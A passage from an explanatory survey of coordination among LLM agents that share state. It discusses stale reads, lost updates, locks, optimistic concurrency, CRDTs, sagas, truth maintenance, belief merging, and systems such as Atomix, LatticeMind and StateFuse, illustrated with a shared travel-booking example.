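| L3 | Tool-effect reordering: an agent's actions take effect in a different order from the one it intended | The old flight is cancelled before the new one is secured |
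| L4 | Phantom tool: an agent plans to use a tool that disappears before the agent acts | The hotel's booking tool goes offline while the agent writes its request |

The order of the levels is partly a choice. Khan says 24 orders are equally valid, and a real system may prevent cascades but allow stale generation. He used proof software to check that his detectors match the definitions and that each level has a working design. The evidence from live agents is strongest for L0 and L1.

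Khan found tool-effect reordering in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. When a model requests several tool calls at once, LangGraph starts them all together, so the quickest takes effect first. In Khan's test, a model had to create a database, fill it in stages and finally open it to users. GPT-4o-mini requested several steps together in all 30 runs, and they took effect out of order in 22. In some of these, the system sent users to a database that didn't exist yet. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one step at a time and avoided the problem. The conversation log still showed the steps in the right order, so a developer reading it would have missed the error. Because the test used simulated delays, the 22 is a poor guide to how often the error happens in practice, but the flaw in the framework is real. Running the calls one by one prevented the reordering.

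The framework assumes deterministic output, meaning that a model always gives the same answer to the same input, but real models usually don't. Khan's proofs about recorded runs hold without this assumption, but it matters for judging whether a stale read did any harm. The detector reports every changed value, even though the agent might have written the same thing had it read the new value.

To measure the effect of stale reads, Khan gave agents the fresh value and checked whether their decisions changed. In a controlled task where an agent assigned priorities to support tickets, 75 per cent of decisions changed. In other tests, a reviewer assessing a shared document changed its verdict in all 43 cases, while an editor writing its own text changed its decision in none of 100. A stale read is therefore much more dangerous for an agent that judges or acts on a value than for one that barely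 uses it.

### Lost updates in deployed software

ByteDance's agent application deer-flow had a bug that made a user's to-do list disappear when the agents finished working. Khan reproduced the loss with the project's own code. By default, a LangGraph field keeps only the last value written to it, so a later step that sent an empty to-do field erased the list. This could happen even if the two writes came at different times, because the later step replaced a whole field that it had no reason to touch. In Khan's test, a rule that merged updates instead of replacing the field preserved both items, but it then clashed with another component that defined the field differently.

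Khan also tested Letta, a system in which several agents can share a block of memory. In each of six rounds, he had four agents read a shared plan and append their next step at the same time. Of the 24 additions, 18 disappeared without an error message. Letta's documentation warns about this and advises giving each agent its own section. DeLM's board avoids the problem because its agents can add entries but can't edit or delete them.

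Stale generation is harder to find in existing systems. Khan's detector found none in 600 recorded runs from the MAST collection, mostly because few of those systems let one agent change an entry that another was using. Letta shows each agent the current memory before every generation step, which prevents stale generation as Khan defines it. But stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 sessions in which a planner, an executor and a monitor shared an editable workspace, a pattern Khan modelled on LangGraph's public examples. How often it occurs in commercial use is unknown.

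### Locks

The most direct remedy is a lock. The booking agent locks the date before reading it, and no other agent can change it until the booking is complete. The reservation will then match the date in the store, but the user's change has to wait for half a minute. If an agent keeps files locked while it works on a program for hours, everyone else who needs them may have to wait that long.

Locks can also cause a deadlock. Suppose the booking agent locks the date and then needs the budget, while the budget agent has locked the budget and needs the date. Neither can finish until the system stops one of them and discards its work. Lyu and colleagues tested locks on ten tasks chosen because agents would often conflict. Trials averaged 0.81 deadlocks, and with locks the agents finished only 1.04 times as fast as agents working one after another.

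Shorter locks don't solve the problem. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) simulated a shop in which one agent had to cancel an order while another changed its delivery address. When an agent locked the order only during each read or write, the agents broke the shop's rules 4.9 times per run, compared with 5.0 times without locks. The violations continued because one agent could still change the order while the other was planning and held no lock. Holding the lock for the whole job prevented every violation but also delayed agents working on unrelated orders.

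In Khan's tests, locks added cost mainly in one workload, where three agents passed a support ticket along a pipeline. Locks raised the cost of that workload to 1.6 times that of the unprotected version with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. He found no clear difference in two simpler workloads.

### Checking before the write

In optimistic concurrency control, every agent proceeds without waiting, and the system checks for conflicts at the end. When the booking agent reads the date, it records that the date is at version 7. Before the agent's write takes effect, the system checks that the date is still at version 7. If the calendar agent has changed it, the system rejects the write and the booking agent starts again with 21 June. The final check and the write are together called a commit, and a rejected attempt is called an abort.

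The check has to cover everything the agent relied on, including entries it read but did not write. In the cluster example, Agent B created a new service that no other agent was writing to, so only a check on the version it had copied would have revealed the conflict.

Every abort discards the model's output, so the cost depends on how often agents have to retry. In the illustration above, an agent that retries until nothing has changed needs on average

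1/(1 − P) = exp(rT)

attempts. That is 1.1 for a half-minute task that depends on one entry, and 2.7 if it depends on ten. A five-minute task that depends on ten entries would need about 22,000 attempts, so in practice it would never finish. For long tasks, the system must either check less or save part of the work.

A snapshot gives an agent a fixed view of the store at one moment. Other agents can keep writing without the reader seeing a mixture of old and new entries, such as the new travel date with a hotel chosen for the old one. But a snapshot alone doesn't prevent stale generation. The booking agent's snapshot shows 14 June because that was the travel date when the system took the snapshot. Khan therefore combines snapshots with a check at commit that the entries the agent read haven't changed.

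Database systems often skip this check for read-only operations. This leaves a gap with agents, because an agent can read an entry and pass on its conclusion in a message. In Khan's support-ticket workload, an agent sometimes read the first version of a ticket and passed on its judgement after another agent had revised the ticket. Stale generation still occurred in 3 per cent of sessions. Checking read-only operations as well closes the gap.

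Khan found that snapshots with checks added about 8 per cent to token use in one workload, with the chance of an abort set to 5 per cent. In his larger comparison between sessions, he detected no extra cost. These low figures need some caution because, in the workload where an editor and a reviewer shared a document, the system rejected the reviewer's write in every session, so the user paid about the same for less finished work. When Khan deliberately increased conflicts, each abort required roughly one additional generation.

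Lyu and colleagues measured a much higher overhead on their ten tasks. Checking and retrying used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the agents one after another and was slightly slower, at 0.93 times the speed. The two results are compatible, because Lyu and colleagues chose tasks with frequent conflicts, while Khan's low figures come from short tasks with few retries. The agents in Lyu and colleagues' tests still needed some protection, since those with no coordination passed only 13 per cent of the trials.

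### Repairing instead of restarting

Language models can often judge whether a changed value matters, which databases can't do. CoAgent, a system by Lyu and colleagues, uses this ability. It fixes an order for the agents before they start, then lets them run in parallel. If an agent changes something that a later agent in the order has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent. That agent then decides whether the change affects its plan and redoes only the steps that depended on what changed. For the June trip, the booking agent could keep its choice of airline and its notes on luggage, and change only the dates. If two writes have already taken effect in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes them and reapplies them in the right order.

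On the same ten tasks, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after another, used 1.15 times as many tokens, and was within 5 per cent on correctness. But its guarantee holds only if the agents judge the notifications correctly. With DeepSeek v4 flash, an inexpensive model, an agent misjudged whether a change was relevant in 5 per cent of trials.

*Position* (2026), which argues for better concurrency control in agent systems, suggests research into interrupting a model partway through its answer. This could let a harness waste less work. The booking agent would stop as soon as the date changed, instead of finishing a request that the system would reject.

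### Data that merges automatically

Some kinds of data can accept simultaneous changes without discarding any. In a conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, each agent changes its own copy, and the copies exchange their changes. All the copies end up the same, whatever order the changes arrive in. For example, if one agent adds a museum to a set of places to visit and another adds a restaurant, the merged set contains both, whichever change arrives first.

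A travel date is harder to merge than a list, because the trip can start on only one day. A common rule keeps only the latest write, so all the copies agree, but one agent's change is lost. Conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs) also can't enforce a rule that covers several entries. If 300 euros remain and two agents each add a 200-euro excursion, the merged list keeps both and exceeds the budget.

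Pugachev (2025), in *CodeCRDT*, applied the method to programming. One agent writes the outline of a web application and marks the missing parts as tasks. Up to five others fill them in at the same time, all editing one shared document. To claim a task, an agent carries out four steps:

1. It looks for a task that no other agent has claimed.
2. It writes its own name beside the task.
3. It waits 50 milliseconds while the copies exchange their changes.
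4. It reads the name again and starts work only if the name is still its own.

If two agents write their names at once, the CRDT keeps the same name in every copy. Pugachev proves that only one agent can win, but his proof assumes that the copies agree by the time the agents look again. He also reports that half the updates take longer than 50 milliseconds to arrive and one in twenty takes longer than 200. An agent that has lost might therefore still see its own name, and both agents would do the task. DeLM also gives a task to the first agent that claims it, but through a central queue.

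In the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents built six small applications. They built each application 50 times working in sequence and 50 times working in parallel, for 600 trials.

| Application | Time in sequence (seconds) | Time in parallel (seconds) | Change in time | Change in code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45.5 | 35.9 | −21.1% | −11% |
| Markdown editor | 69.3 | 64.3 | −7.2% | −12% |
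| Registration form | 56.1 | 52.2 | −7.1% | +10% |
| Dashboard | 64.4 | 83.2 | +29.1% | +98% |
| Pomodoro timer | 56.3 | 76.5 | +35.9% | +82% |
| Algorithm visualiser | 66.4 | 92.6 | +39.4% | +189% |

Parallel work was faster for three applications and slower for three. In the slower ones, the agents also wrote far more code. Pugachev argues that coordination itself was efficient, because parallel agents took less time per character in five of the six tasks. This is only a partial defence, because extra characters don't in themselves help a user who is waiting for a working application. Some of the extra code did seem useful. A model rated the parallel versions 25 per cent higher for runtime efficiency but 7.7 per cent lower for code quality. No person checked those ratings.

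The text merged without failure in all 600 trials, but the merged code sometimes contained conflicts. Two agents might define the same function, or one might pass a date as text to a function that expects a number. The CRDT preserves both pieces of text and can't detect the error. Pugachev inspected 60 runs and estimated that 5 to 10 per cent had such conflicts. The same passage also gives figures of 20 per cent for simple tasks and 80 per cent for complex ones. If these measure the same thing, they don't fit the estimate, so the true rate is uncertain. The method avoids discarding a model's output, but another agent has to find and repair the conflicts. Git, a common tool for combining changes to code, has the same problem. It detects conflicting edits to the same lines, but the merged program may still fail to run.

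### Actions that can't be undone

All these methods work best when the system can hold back or reverse a write. Once the booking agent has paid for a flight, restoring an earlier version of the board won't return the money. One remedy, the saga, dates from 1987. Each step in a saga has a compensating action, such as cancelling a reservation, and if a later step fails, the system carries out these actions in reverse order. SagaLLM applies this to language-model agents. Khan judges that it prevents cascades when every action has a suitable compensation, but doesn't prevent stale generation. After compensation, the agent has to plan again, and the user may have to pay a cancellation fee.

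Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Atomix, which Mohammadi and colleagues built, therefore handles reversible and irreversible actions differently. It makes reservations immediately and cancels them if the job fails. It holds an email until the whole job is ready to commit, and meanwhile tells the agent that the email is queued.

To decide when a job is ready, Atomix numbers the jobs in order. A job *T* with number *e*(*T*) can commit only if

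frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that it read or changed.

A resource's frontier reaches a given number only after every lower-numbered job that uses the resource has finished. Suppose the change of date is job 11 and the booking is job 12. Atomix holds the confirmation email until job 11 has finished. It then detects that the date has changed since the booking agent read it, cancels the reservation and has the agent try again.

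Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should not have been sent because the job had failed or become outdated. A system that relied on compensation sent 400 of them, one that restored a saved state and retried sent 200, and Atomix sent none. All three delivered 500 out of 500 valid emails. Two other methods also stopped all the invalid emails but required more code for each tool. Atomix's result depends on developers labelling each action correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the email as something Atomix could reverse, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 invalid emails.

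Holding an action back doesn't always work. Lyu and colleagues point out that an agent repairing a live system often has to see the effect of one change before choosing the next. Atomix also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions happen together. It releases them one after the other, so a payment may go through and the confirmation then fail.

Even a system that prevents every stale read can leave the user with the wrong ticket. If she moves the trip one second after the agent finishes booking, the agent used the date that was correct at the time, and no check will report a conflict. The agents then need a rule that triggers a new booking when the date changes, like the triggers in PatchBoard's blueprint.

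### The analogy with processor memory

Computer designers faced a similar problem when they built machines with several processors. Each processor keeps recently used data in its own cache, so two caches may hold different values for the same item. A memory consistency model specifies the order in which one processor's writes become visible to the others. Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, argue that agents need such rules too. They compare an agent's immediate context to a cache, and its long-term store to the larger, slower memory behind it. Agents can share one store, which makes reuse easy but lets them overwrite each other. They can also keep separate stores and exchange selected entries, but the stores will come to differ unless something synchronises them. Most systems combine shared and separate stores.

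The analogy is useful for questions of timing, such as when the booking agent should see the new date, but less so for questions of meaning. A processor's instructions specify which addresses they read, while an agent may base a plan on a sentence without recording that it did so. A processor can also discard an outdated value from its cache. An agent's context normally only grows, so 14 June and any reasoning based on it remain after the harness adds the correction.

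In March 2026, Yu and colleagues wrote that nobody had formally defined consistency for multi-agent memory. Khan's definitions, published that June, fill part of the gap, but they are based on recorded values, not on what the values mean. If the calendar agent rewrites "14 June" as "June 14" while the booking agent is working, the detector reports a conflict even though the date is the same. If an entry gives the start of the trip as "the day after the conference" and the conference moves, the start date changes but the entry's text doesn't. The detector will miss this unless the booking agent has also read the conference date. Two entries can also contradict each other even if agents wrote them at different times, and no lock or version check will prevent that.

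## What happens when entries contradict each other?

The user's diary shows a meeting at home at noon on 14 November, the day after the Lisbon conference ends. She accepted it on 20 October, and on 21 October the calendar agent posts that she must be home by noon on the 14th. On 25 October, the booking agent finds an email from 1 October in which she wrote that she would be free all day on the 14th, and posts that she is free that day. The two entries contradict each other because they can't both be true, even though the agents posted them four days apart.

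If no agent notices the contradiction, the return flight depends on which entry the booking agent happens to use. If one does, the system still has to decide which entry to accept, then correct any plans that relied on the other.

### How often agents notice

*Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents notice contradictions in legal documents. It used 11 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work, in which agents review a company's documents before a deal and report anything worrying. The researchers planted 73 contradictions by changing a figure in only some of the documents where it appeared. The agents got their ordinary instructions, with no hint about the changes.

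GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each did every task twice under each of three delegation rules. Under the first rule, a single agent did all the work. Under optional delegation, a lead agent could read the documents itself and could also create workers. Under forced delegation, the workers read separate groups of documents, and the lead could not open any documents. Spending was about the same under all three rules. A report counted as a success only if it flagged the discrepancy and described the figures accurately. The table gives the percentage of the 438 attempts under each rule that reached each stage.

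| Stage | One agent | Optional delegation | Forced delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents read both figures | 50.2 | 62.8 | 68.7 |
| Both figures reached the agent in charge | 50.2 | 54.8 | 24.4 |
| Both figures appeared in the report | 18.3 | 25.8 | 15.8 |
| The report flagged the contradiction | 16.2 | 24.2 | 13.2 |

Forced delegation found more of the evidence but flagged fewer contradictions. Most of the missed contradictions were lost when workers passed on their findings. Between them, the workers read both conflicting figures in 301 cases but reported both in only 106. A worker that has seen only one version of a figure has no reason to suspect a conflict, so it may leave that figure out of its summary.

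The results also depended on whether one worker had read both figures. In the 111 cases where one had, forced delegation flagged 34.2 per cent of the contradictions, while a single agent flagged 22.5 per cent of them. In the 190 cases where the figures were split between workers, forced delegation flagged 10.0 per cent and the single agent 18.9 per cent. The single agent's rate was only slightly lower on the split cases, so those contradictions were probably not much harder in themselves.

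Even when both figures reached the lead, it often missed the contradiction. It flagged 72.2 per cent of contradictions when one worker had supplied both figures, but only 17.1 per cent (6 of 35) when they came from different workers. The second percentage is a rough estimate because the sample is small, and the lead may have had an easier job in the first case if the worker had already pointed out the mismatch. But agents working alone had the same difficulty. GPT-5.6 Luna read both figures in 69.9 per cent of cases and flagged only 15.8 per cent.

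Optional delegation did best with all three models. Haiku created workers in every run, and the share of cases in which it read both figures rose from 21.2 per cent when working alone to 56.2 per cent with optional delegation. The GPT models delegated in fewer than half their runs, and their workers almost never reported both figures, so their smaller gains must have had another cause.

Detection fell from 71 contradictions to 58 under forced delegation, which is a small drop for a test with only 11 tasks. The loss at the handoff was much larger and appeared with all three models. Forced delegation required workers, divided the documents between them and stopped the lead from reading the documents, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

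### What this means for a board

Zhang and colleagues tested a lead agent with workers, not agents that share a board. A board would remove the handoff, but agents would still have to decide what to mention, as in HiddenBench. They may leave a figure off the board because it seems too ordinary, as they may when writing a summary. LbMAS's conflict-resolver can compare only posted entries, so it could not catch a contradiction involving a figure that no agent posted.

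Developers could require agents to post dates, amounts and names, even when they seem unremarkable, and store them by subject. If the calendar agent and the booking agent both had to fill in a "latest return" field, ordinary code could compare the values. This would work only if agents used the same field for the same thing, and it would make the board longer. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this approach, but their results suggest that placing both statements in one context window is not enough.

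### Truth maintenance

Suppose an agent notices the contradiction after the booking agent has chosen an evening flight on the 14th and the budget agent has set aside 40 euros for dinner in Lisbon before the flight. The user confirms the noon meeting, and the system deletes the entry that says she is free. The flight now clashes with the meeting, so an agent might notice the problem. The dinner entry doesn't contradict any other entry, so the 40 euros could stay in the budget until the trip is over.

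Truth maintenance deals with contradictions by storing the reasons for each entry. Jon Doyle described the method in his 1978 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (McAllester, 1990, *Truth Maintenance*). His truth maintenance system was a separate module that kept track of beliefs for a problem-solving program. In his design, a reason can list entries the program must believe and others it must not believe. The program believes an entry as long as at least one of the entry's reasons holds.

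For example, the reason for the evening flight might require that "she is free all day" is believed and "the evening flight is sold out" is not. When the user confirms her meeting, the first condition fails and the module marks the flight as no longer believed. It then does the same to the dinner money, because the flight was its only reason. Both entries stay in the store with their reasons, so the module can restore them if she cancels the meeting.

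If the program reaches a contradiction, the module can follow the reasons back to the assumptions behind it and withdraw one of them. The record shows which assumptions are involved but doesn't necessarily show which is false.

Johan de Kleer's assumption-based system, published in 1986, avoids having to choose immediately. It labels each entry with the smallest sets of assumptions under which it holds. Let D stand for "the diary is up to date" and E for "the email is up to date". The Lisbon entries would have these labels:

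| Entry | Holds if |
|---|---|
| She must be home by noon | D |
| She is free all day | E |
| Take the evening flight | E |
| Set aside 40 euros for dinner | E |
| Book the hotel for three nights | either D or E, or neither |

The system records that D and E can't both be true, and it can then develop both plans side by side, much as Hearsay-II kept rival interpretations on its board. The labels also show that the booking agent can reserve the hotel before anyone settles the date of the email. But the number of combinations can grow quickly. Ten independent assumptions, each true or false, have 1,024 possible combinations.

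Both methods need an accurate record of reasons, and language-model agents don't reliably produce one. If the budget agent doesn't record that the dinner depends on the flight, the 40 euros will stay on the board after the correction. If it lists everything it has read as a reason, a small correction could cause half the entries on the board to be withdrawn. Khan's protection against causal cascades, where a result remains after the work behind it is withdrawn, needs the same kind of record.

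### Belief merging

Belief merging is a way to choose between contradictory statements when no source deserves priority. Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, contrast it with belief revision, where one piece of information takes precedence over another. Most of the methods they review treat the sources as equally reliable.

One common method lists the possible outcomes, measures how far each is from what each agent believes, and chooses the closest. In symbols, the distance from outcome ω to a group of agents is

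d(ω) = f(d(ω, K₁), …, d(ω, Kₙ)),

where Kᵢ is what agent i believes and f combines the separate distances. The simplest distance counts the statements on which the outcome and the agent differ. The method can also exclude outcomes that break a fixed rule, such as a spending limit.

Suppose two agents hold that A and B are both true, and a third holds that both are false.

| Outcome | Distance from agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total | Largest |
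|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only A true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Only B true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both false | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Minimising the total distance gives "both true", the majority's view, while minimising the largest distance gives "exactly one is true", which no agent holds. Konieczny and Pino Pérez call the first kind of method a majority operator and the second kind arbitration. Their main example of arbitration compares the largest distances, breaks ties with the next largest, and so on, and it also gives "exactly one is true" here.

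With majority operators, a view prevails if enough agents repeat it. A developer who ran ten copies of the booking agent could outvote the calendar agent without adding any evidence. Merging resembles voting and shares some of its paradoxes.

### When a compromise is acceptable

Suppose some of three agents record that a hotel includes both breakfast and an airport transfer, and the rest record that it includes neither. If one of the agents is right about both, a merged entry saying that the hotel includes exactly one of them must be wrong, even though it minimizes the largest disagreement with any agent.

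Agents may also make separate mistakes about each statement. Suppose each agent is right about each statement with probability *p*, all errors are independent, and every outcome was equally likely beforehand. Given what the three agents hold, the probabilities are

both true: p²; exactly one true: 2p(1 − p); both false: (1 − p)².

If the first two agents err independently and each is right with probability p = 0.8, the chances that both, exactly one or neither is right are 64, 32 and 4 per cent, so the majority's answer is the best choice. With p = 0.6, the chances are 36, 48 and 16 per cent. "Exactly one" is now the most likely answer, but only because it covers two outcomes, each with a probability of 24 per cent. If the two agents had read the same hotel page, their errors would not be independent, and a mistake on that page would count twice.

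Compromises are easier to defend when agents combine wishes. Konieczny and Pino Pérez describe four co-owners of a block of flats who are deciding whether to build a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park. Building two or more would raise the rent. Two owners want all three and don't mind the increase. The third wants nothing built and a low rent, and the fourth wants the tennis court and the car park without an increase. Minimising the total distance from the owners' wishes leads them to build everything and raise the rent. Arbitration gives them either the tennis court or the car park at the present rent. None of them asked for this, but it leaves nobody as dissatisfied as the third owner would be if everything were built.

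Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis give a similar example in *Disjunctive Merging*. John wants sushi and then a film, while Mary wants risotto and then the theatre. They could agree on sushi and the theatre. But if several doctors each write a prescription for the same patient, combining parts of the prescriptions could harm the patient. For cases like this, Everaere and colleagues define a condition that the merged result must be something at least one agent accepts, provided the fixed rules allow such a result.

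The prescriptions show that a compromise can be dangerous even when agents are choosing actions rather than deciding what is true. The risk depends on whether the parts of each agent's proposal still work when separated. A traveller can usually combine one agent's choice of museum with another's choice of restaurant, but a flight chosen by one agent may land too late for check-in at a hotel chosen by another.

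Everaere and colleagues also developed quota operators, which accept any outcome that enough agents accept. With a quota of two, the group in the first example would choose "both true". With a quota of one, it would accept "both true" or "both false" without choosing between them. Neither quota allows "exactly one".

### Testing common rules on the return date

Systems for language-model agents usually handle contradictions more simply. According to *StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026), many let one entry overwrite another under rules that are hard to inspect. They may keep the newest entry or the one with the highest confidence, or have a model choose between them. Other systems keep both entries.

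These rules depend heavily on provenance, as the Lisbon contradiction shows. The table applies them to two versions of the story, using invented confidence figures. In the first, the email dates from 1 October and the noon meeting is still on. In the second, the user wrote the email on 24 October, after cancelling the meeting, but forgot to update her diary. The agents post the same statements on the same days in both versions.

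| Rule | Email from 1 October | Email from 24 October |
|---|---|---|
| The newest entry wins | Wrong | Right |
| The most confident entry wins (booking agent 95 per cent, calendar agent 90) | Wrong | Right |
| The majority wins, after the budget agent repeats the booking agent's statement | Wrong | Right |
| The diary always outranks email | Right | Wrong |
| The newest evidence wins | Right | Right |
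| A model judges | Depends on what the entries record | Depends on what the entries record |
| The system keeps both and asks her | Right, if she answers | Right, if she answers |

The newest entry may be based on older evidence. In the first version, the booking agent wrote on 25 October about an email that was more than three weeks old. A system that records only the time of each entry can't distinguish this from a real change of plan. The other simple rules also give the same answer in both versions, so each is wrong in one of them.

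Comparing the dates of the evidence works here, but it can fail. If the user later told a friend that she "might stay in Lisbon all weekend", that remark would be newer than the diary entry but still a poor reason to miss the meeting. A model could consider the wording as well as the dates, but only if the entries include or link to the email and the diary entry. Otherwise it would have to guess between "home by noon" and "free all day".

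### LatticeMind

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LatticeMind*, combine several of these approaches. Their system marks each entry as proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded, so a later agent can see how earlier agents left a disagreement. It has four update rules:

1. If two statements about the same fact are incompatible, it confirms the better supported one and keeps the other as contested or superseded.
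2. If useful plans compete for a resource or depend on each other in a circle, it keeps them visible and has the agents plan again.
3. If two entries give different values for the same field, it makes the winner the current value and marks the other as contested.
4. If an entry repeats a value already in the store, it adds the new sources to the existing entry.

Ordinary code checks for circular dependencies and overlapping use of resources. A language model then decides the cases that depend on what the entries mean.

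Zhou and colleagues developed the third rule to track changes in software projects. It gives each kind of evidence a fixed weight, such as 60 for a change to the code, 12 for a person's note and 4 for an observation marked as stale. Evidence linked to a saved version of the code gets another 40 points. If the weights are equal, the rule chooses the newer statement, and a model decides only if that doesn't break the tie. A travel version that ranked diaries above emails would choose the wrong return time in the second Lisbon story, because it would compare dates only when the weights were equal.

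The main test used 75 questions from ConflictBank, a benchmark of contradictory sources. Three agents each read one source. Zhou and colleagues renamed the sources A, B and C because the original names, such as "authoritative source", could give away the answer. All the systems used Qwen3-Max.

| Method | Correct answers, per cent |
|---|---|
| LatticeMind | 97 |
| One agent reading all three sources | 63 |
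| Majority vote | 61 |
| A model choosing between answers | 60 |
| Debate | 45 |
| Merging the findings without resolving contradictions | 32 |

This is a large lead. In a separate run on 50 questions, removing either the code's checks or the model's decisions lowered accuracy by 12 to 14 points, though the loss without the checks could be due to chance in a sample this small. LatticeMind seems to gain from comparing the evidence for each statement before it answers. The agents label the kind of evidence they find using clues such as citations, dates and the way a source describes itself, so a false statement that looked official might also be favored.

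The test provides little evidence about whether agents can notice contradictions, because every question had sources that disagreed, and in the 50-question run the checks reported a violation for every pair of agents. Zhang and colleagues instead used documents in which the agents had to find a few contradictory figures among many others.

LatticeMind had mixed results on other tasks. In a simulated software project with many outdated notes, it answered 83 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 70 per cent for the best summary method. It did particularly well on questions about when a change happened and what evidence supported it. But on the histories of two real software changes, it scored 51 per cent, while a single summary by a language model scored 61. On ten travel-planning tasks, LatticeMind met 80 per cent of the constraints and a single agent met 97. Zhou and colleagues present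 the second rule, for competing plans, only as a safety measure and don't claim to have shown that it improves results.

### StateFuse

Volkov and colleagues argue that shared memory should keep contradictions visible and let whoever uses it choose between them. In their system, StateFuse, agents can add statements, evidence, decisions and retractions, but can't change existing entries. When StateFuse merges two copies of the store, it keeps all the entries from both. It then hides retracted statements and groups the rest by subject. If a field that should have only one value has several, StateFuse shows them as a contradiction.

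In one example, an agent records a project deadline of 25 March and another records 26 March. An agent that needs the deadline for a plan can choose one date or leave the question open. Either way, both dates stay in the record, and another agent can decide differently for its own task.

Volkov and colleagues tested StateFuse on 282 questions with contradictory facts from MemoryAgentBench, where the correct answer usually follows the latest statement. StateFuse was no more accurate than simpler systems. It got 97.5 per cent right, the same as a store that kept only the latest statement, but it showed the contradiction every time, while the other store never did.

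A cautious version of StateFuse, which refused to choose when the evidence was close, scored only 64.9 per cent. Judging by the percentages, it declined to answer 93 questions, of which the ordinary version had answered 92 correctly and one incorrectly.

Caution worked much better in a second test of 50 artificial tasks, where each system could check some facts before acting. The cautious version of StateFuse succeeded on all 50. Agents using the store that kept only the latest statement succeeded on 60 per cent and acted confidently on wrong information in the other 40 per cent. StateFuse without the cautious rule kept every contradiction visible but still failed on 20 per cent, so the agents needed to act on the warning as well as see it. When Volkov and colleagues added the same cautious rule to a plain log of all the statements, the log did just as well as StateFuse with that rule.

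StateFuse's clearest advantage was in making corrections. An agent can retract one entry, or it can retract a statement wherever it appears, including in copies that arrive later. Suppose the user says that the email of 1 October is out of date. The second kind of retraction would still work if another agent found the same email a week later. In a small test, retracting the statement succeeded in all 13 cases, while retracting individual entries succeeded in 10.

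Permanently retracting a statement is risky because, under StateFuse's formal definition, a new entry with the same subject and value stays hidden even if it has become true again. If an agent permanently retracted the noon meeting after the user cancelled it, and she later reinstated it, the agents might not see the new entry. StateFuse also doesn't automatically retract entries that depended on the withdrawn one, so the evening flight and the dinner money would need separate corrections, which truth maintenance would handle.

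### When to ask the user

Keeping both statements only postpones the decision if an agent has to act. Asking the user makes sense when

p × L > c,

where *p* is the chance that the preferred statement is wrong, *L* is the loss from acting on it, and *c* is the cost of asking. Suppose a wrong flight would cost 240 euros and the user would pay 5 euros to avoid an interruption. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance of an error is above about 2 per cent.

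This helps explain the difference between the two StateFuse tests. On the questions the cautious version declined to answer, the preferred answer was wrong only once in 93, or about 1 per cent. At that rate, the expected loss on the flight would be 2.60 euros, less than the cost of asking. In the artificial tasks, the store that kept only the latest statement was wrong 40 per cent of the time, which would make the expected loss 96 euros.

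Agents will rarely know the chance of an error this precisely. They can often reduce that chance by checking the date and wording of the original evidence, which requires nothing from the user. If that doesn't settle the question, the booking agent can still book a refundable hotel, but should ask her before paying for a flight she can't change.

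## How do agents make a joint plan and keep to it?

Suppose the user confirms that she must be home by noon on 14 November, so her agents now agree on the facts. Each agent then makes its own plan. The calendar agent will block out the days of the trip. The booking agent will pay for the flight today and the hotel tomorrow. The budget agent will move any unspent money into her savings account tonight. Each plan is reasonable, and together they seem to cover the trip, but the budget agent will move the hotel money before the booking agent can pay.

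A joint plan could contain almost the same steps, but each agent would have to fit its steps to the others' and tell them when something changed. The philosopher John Searle illustrated this difference in *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990). When rain starts in a park, people run to the same shelter, each for their own sake. A ballet company might make the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers are acting together, and if one stumbled, the others would have a reason to adjust.

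### Announce, bid and award

Reid Smith's *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980) describes how agents can divide work by negotiation. An agent with a task to give away acts as its manager and broadcasts an announcement with a description of the task, the agents eligible to bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes. The other agents compare announcements and bid on the tasks that suit them. The manager awards the task to the best bidder, which can split it up and announce the parts in the same way. Smith's main example was a network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic.

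For the Lisbon trip, a contract net manager might announce that it needs three hotel nights near the conference, ask for prices and cancellation terms, and close the bidding after ten minutes. Bidders only describe what they could offer. The helpers in Salemi and colleagues' system also volunteer, but they do the work before the central agent chooses among them.

The contract net settles who does each task, but it doesn't ensure that the results fit together. For example, the best flight may land late at night at the opposite end of the city from the best hotel. A manager can include such constraints in the task announcement only if it knows about them beforehand.

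### Partial global planning

Edmund Durfee and Victor Lesser addressed this problem in *Partial Global Planning* (1991). They tested their method on a simulated network of sensors that had to track vehicles moving from one sensor's area to the next. Each node was a small blackboard system descended from Hearsay-II.

A node makes a local plan with its goals, the rough order of its main steps and an estimate of how long each will take. It then sends other nodes a summary of the plan. A node that receives a summary checks whether the sender's goal and its own are parts of a larger one, such as following the same vehicle. If they are, it combines the two plans into a partial global plan, which shows who will do what and when, and where the results will be combined. It then looks for a better order of steps and changes its own local plan to match.

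For example, two nodes might both cover the strip where their areas meet. The partial global plan lets one of them skip it. If one node has clear data, it can also process that data first and send its neighbour a prediction of where the vehicle will appear, which helps the neighbour ignore noise.

The plan is partial because no node needs to know everything, and nodes can act before they all agree. Plans change as data arrive, so Durfee and Lesser let nodes ignore small delays and send an update only when a step falls behind by more than a set threshold. Nodes replan constantly if the threshold is low and rely on outdated plans if it is high. DeLM's agents did something similar without a formal method. One agent posted the five parameters it meant to tune, and another changed its plan in response.

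### What the budget agent owes the others

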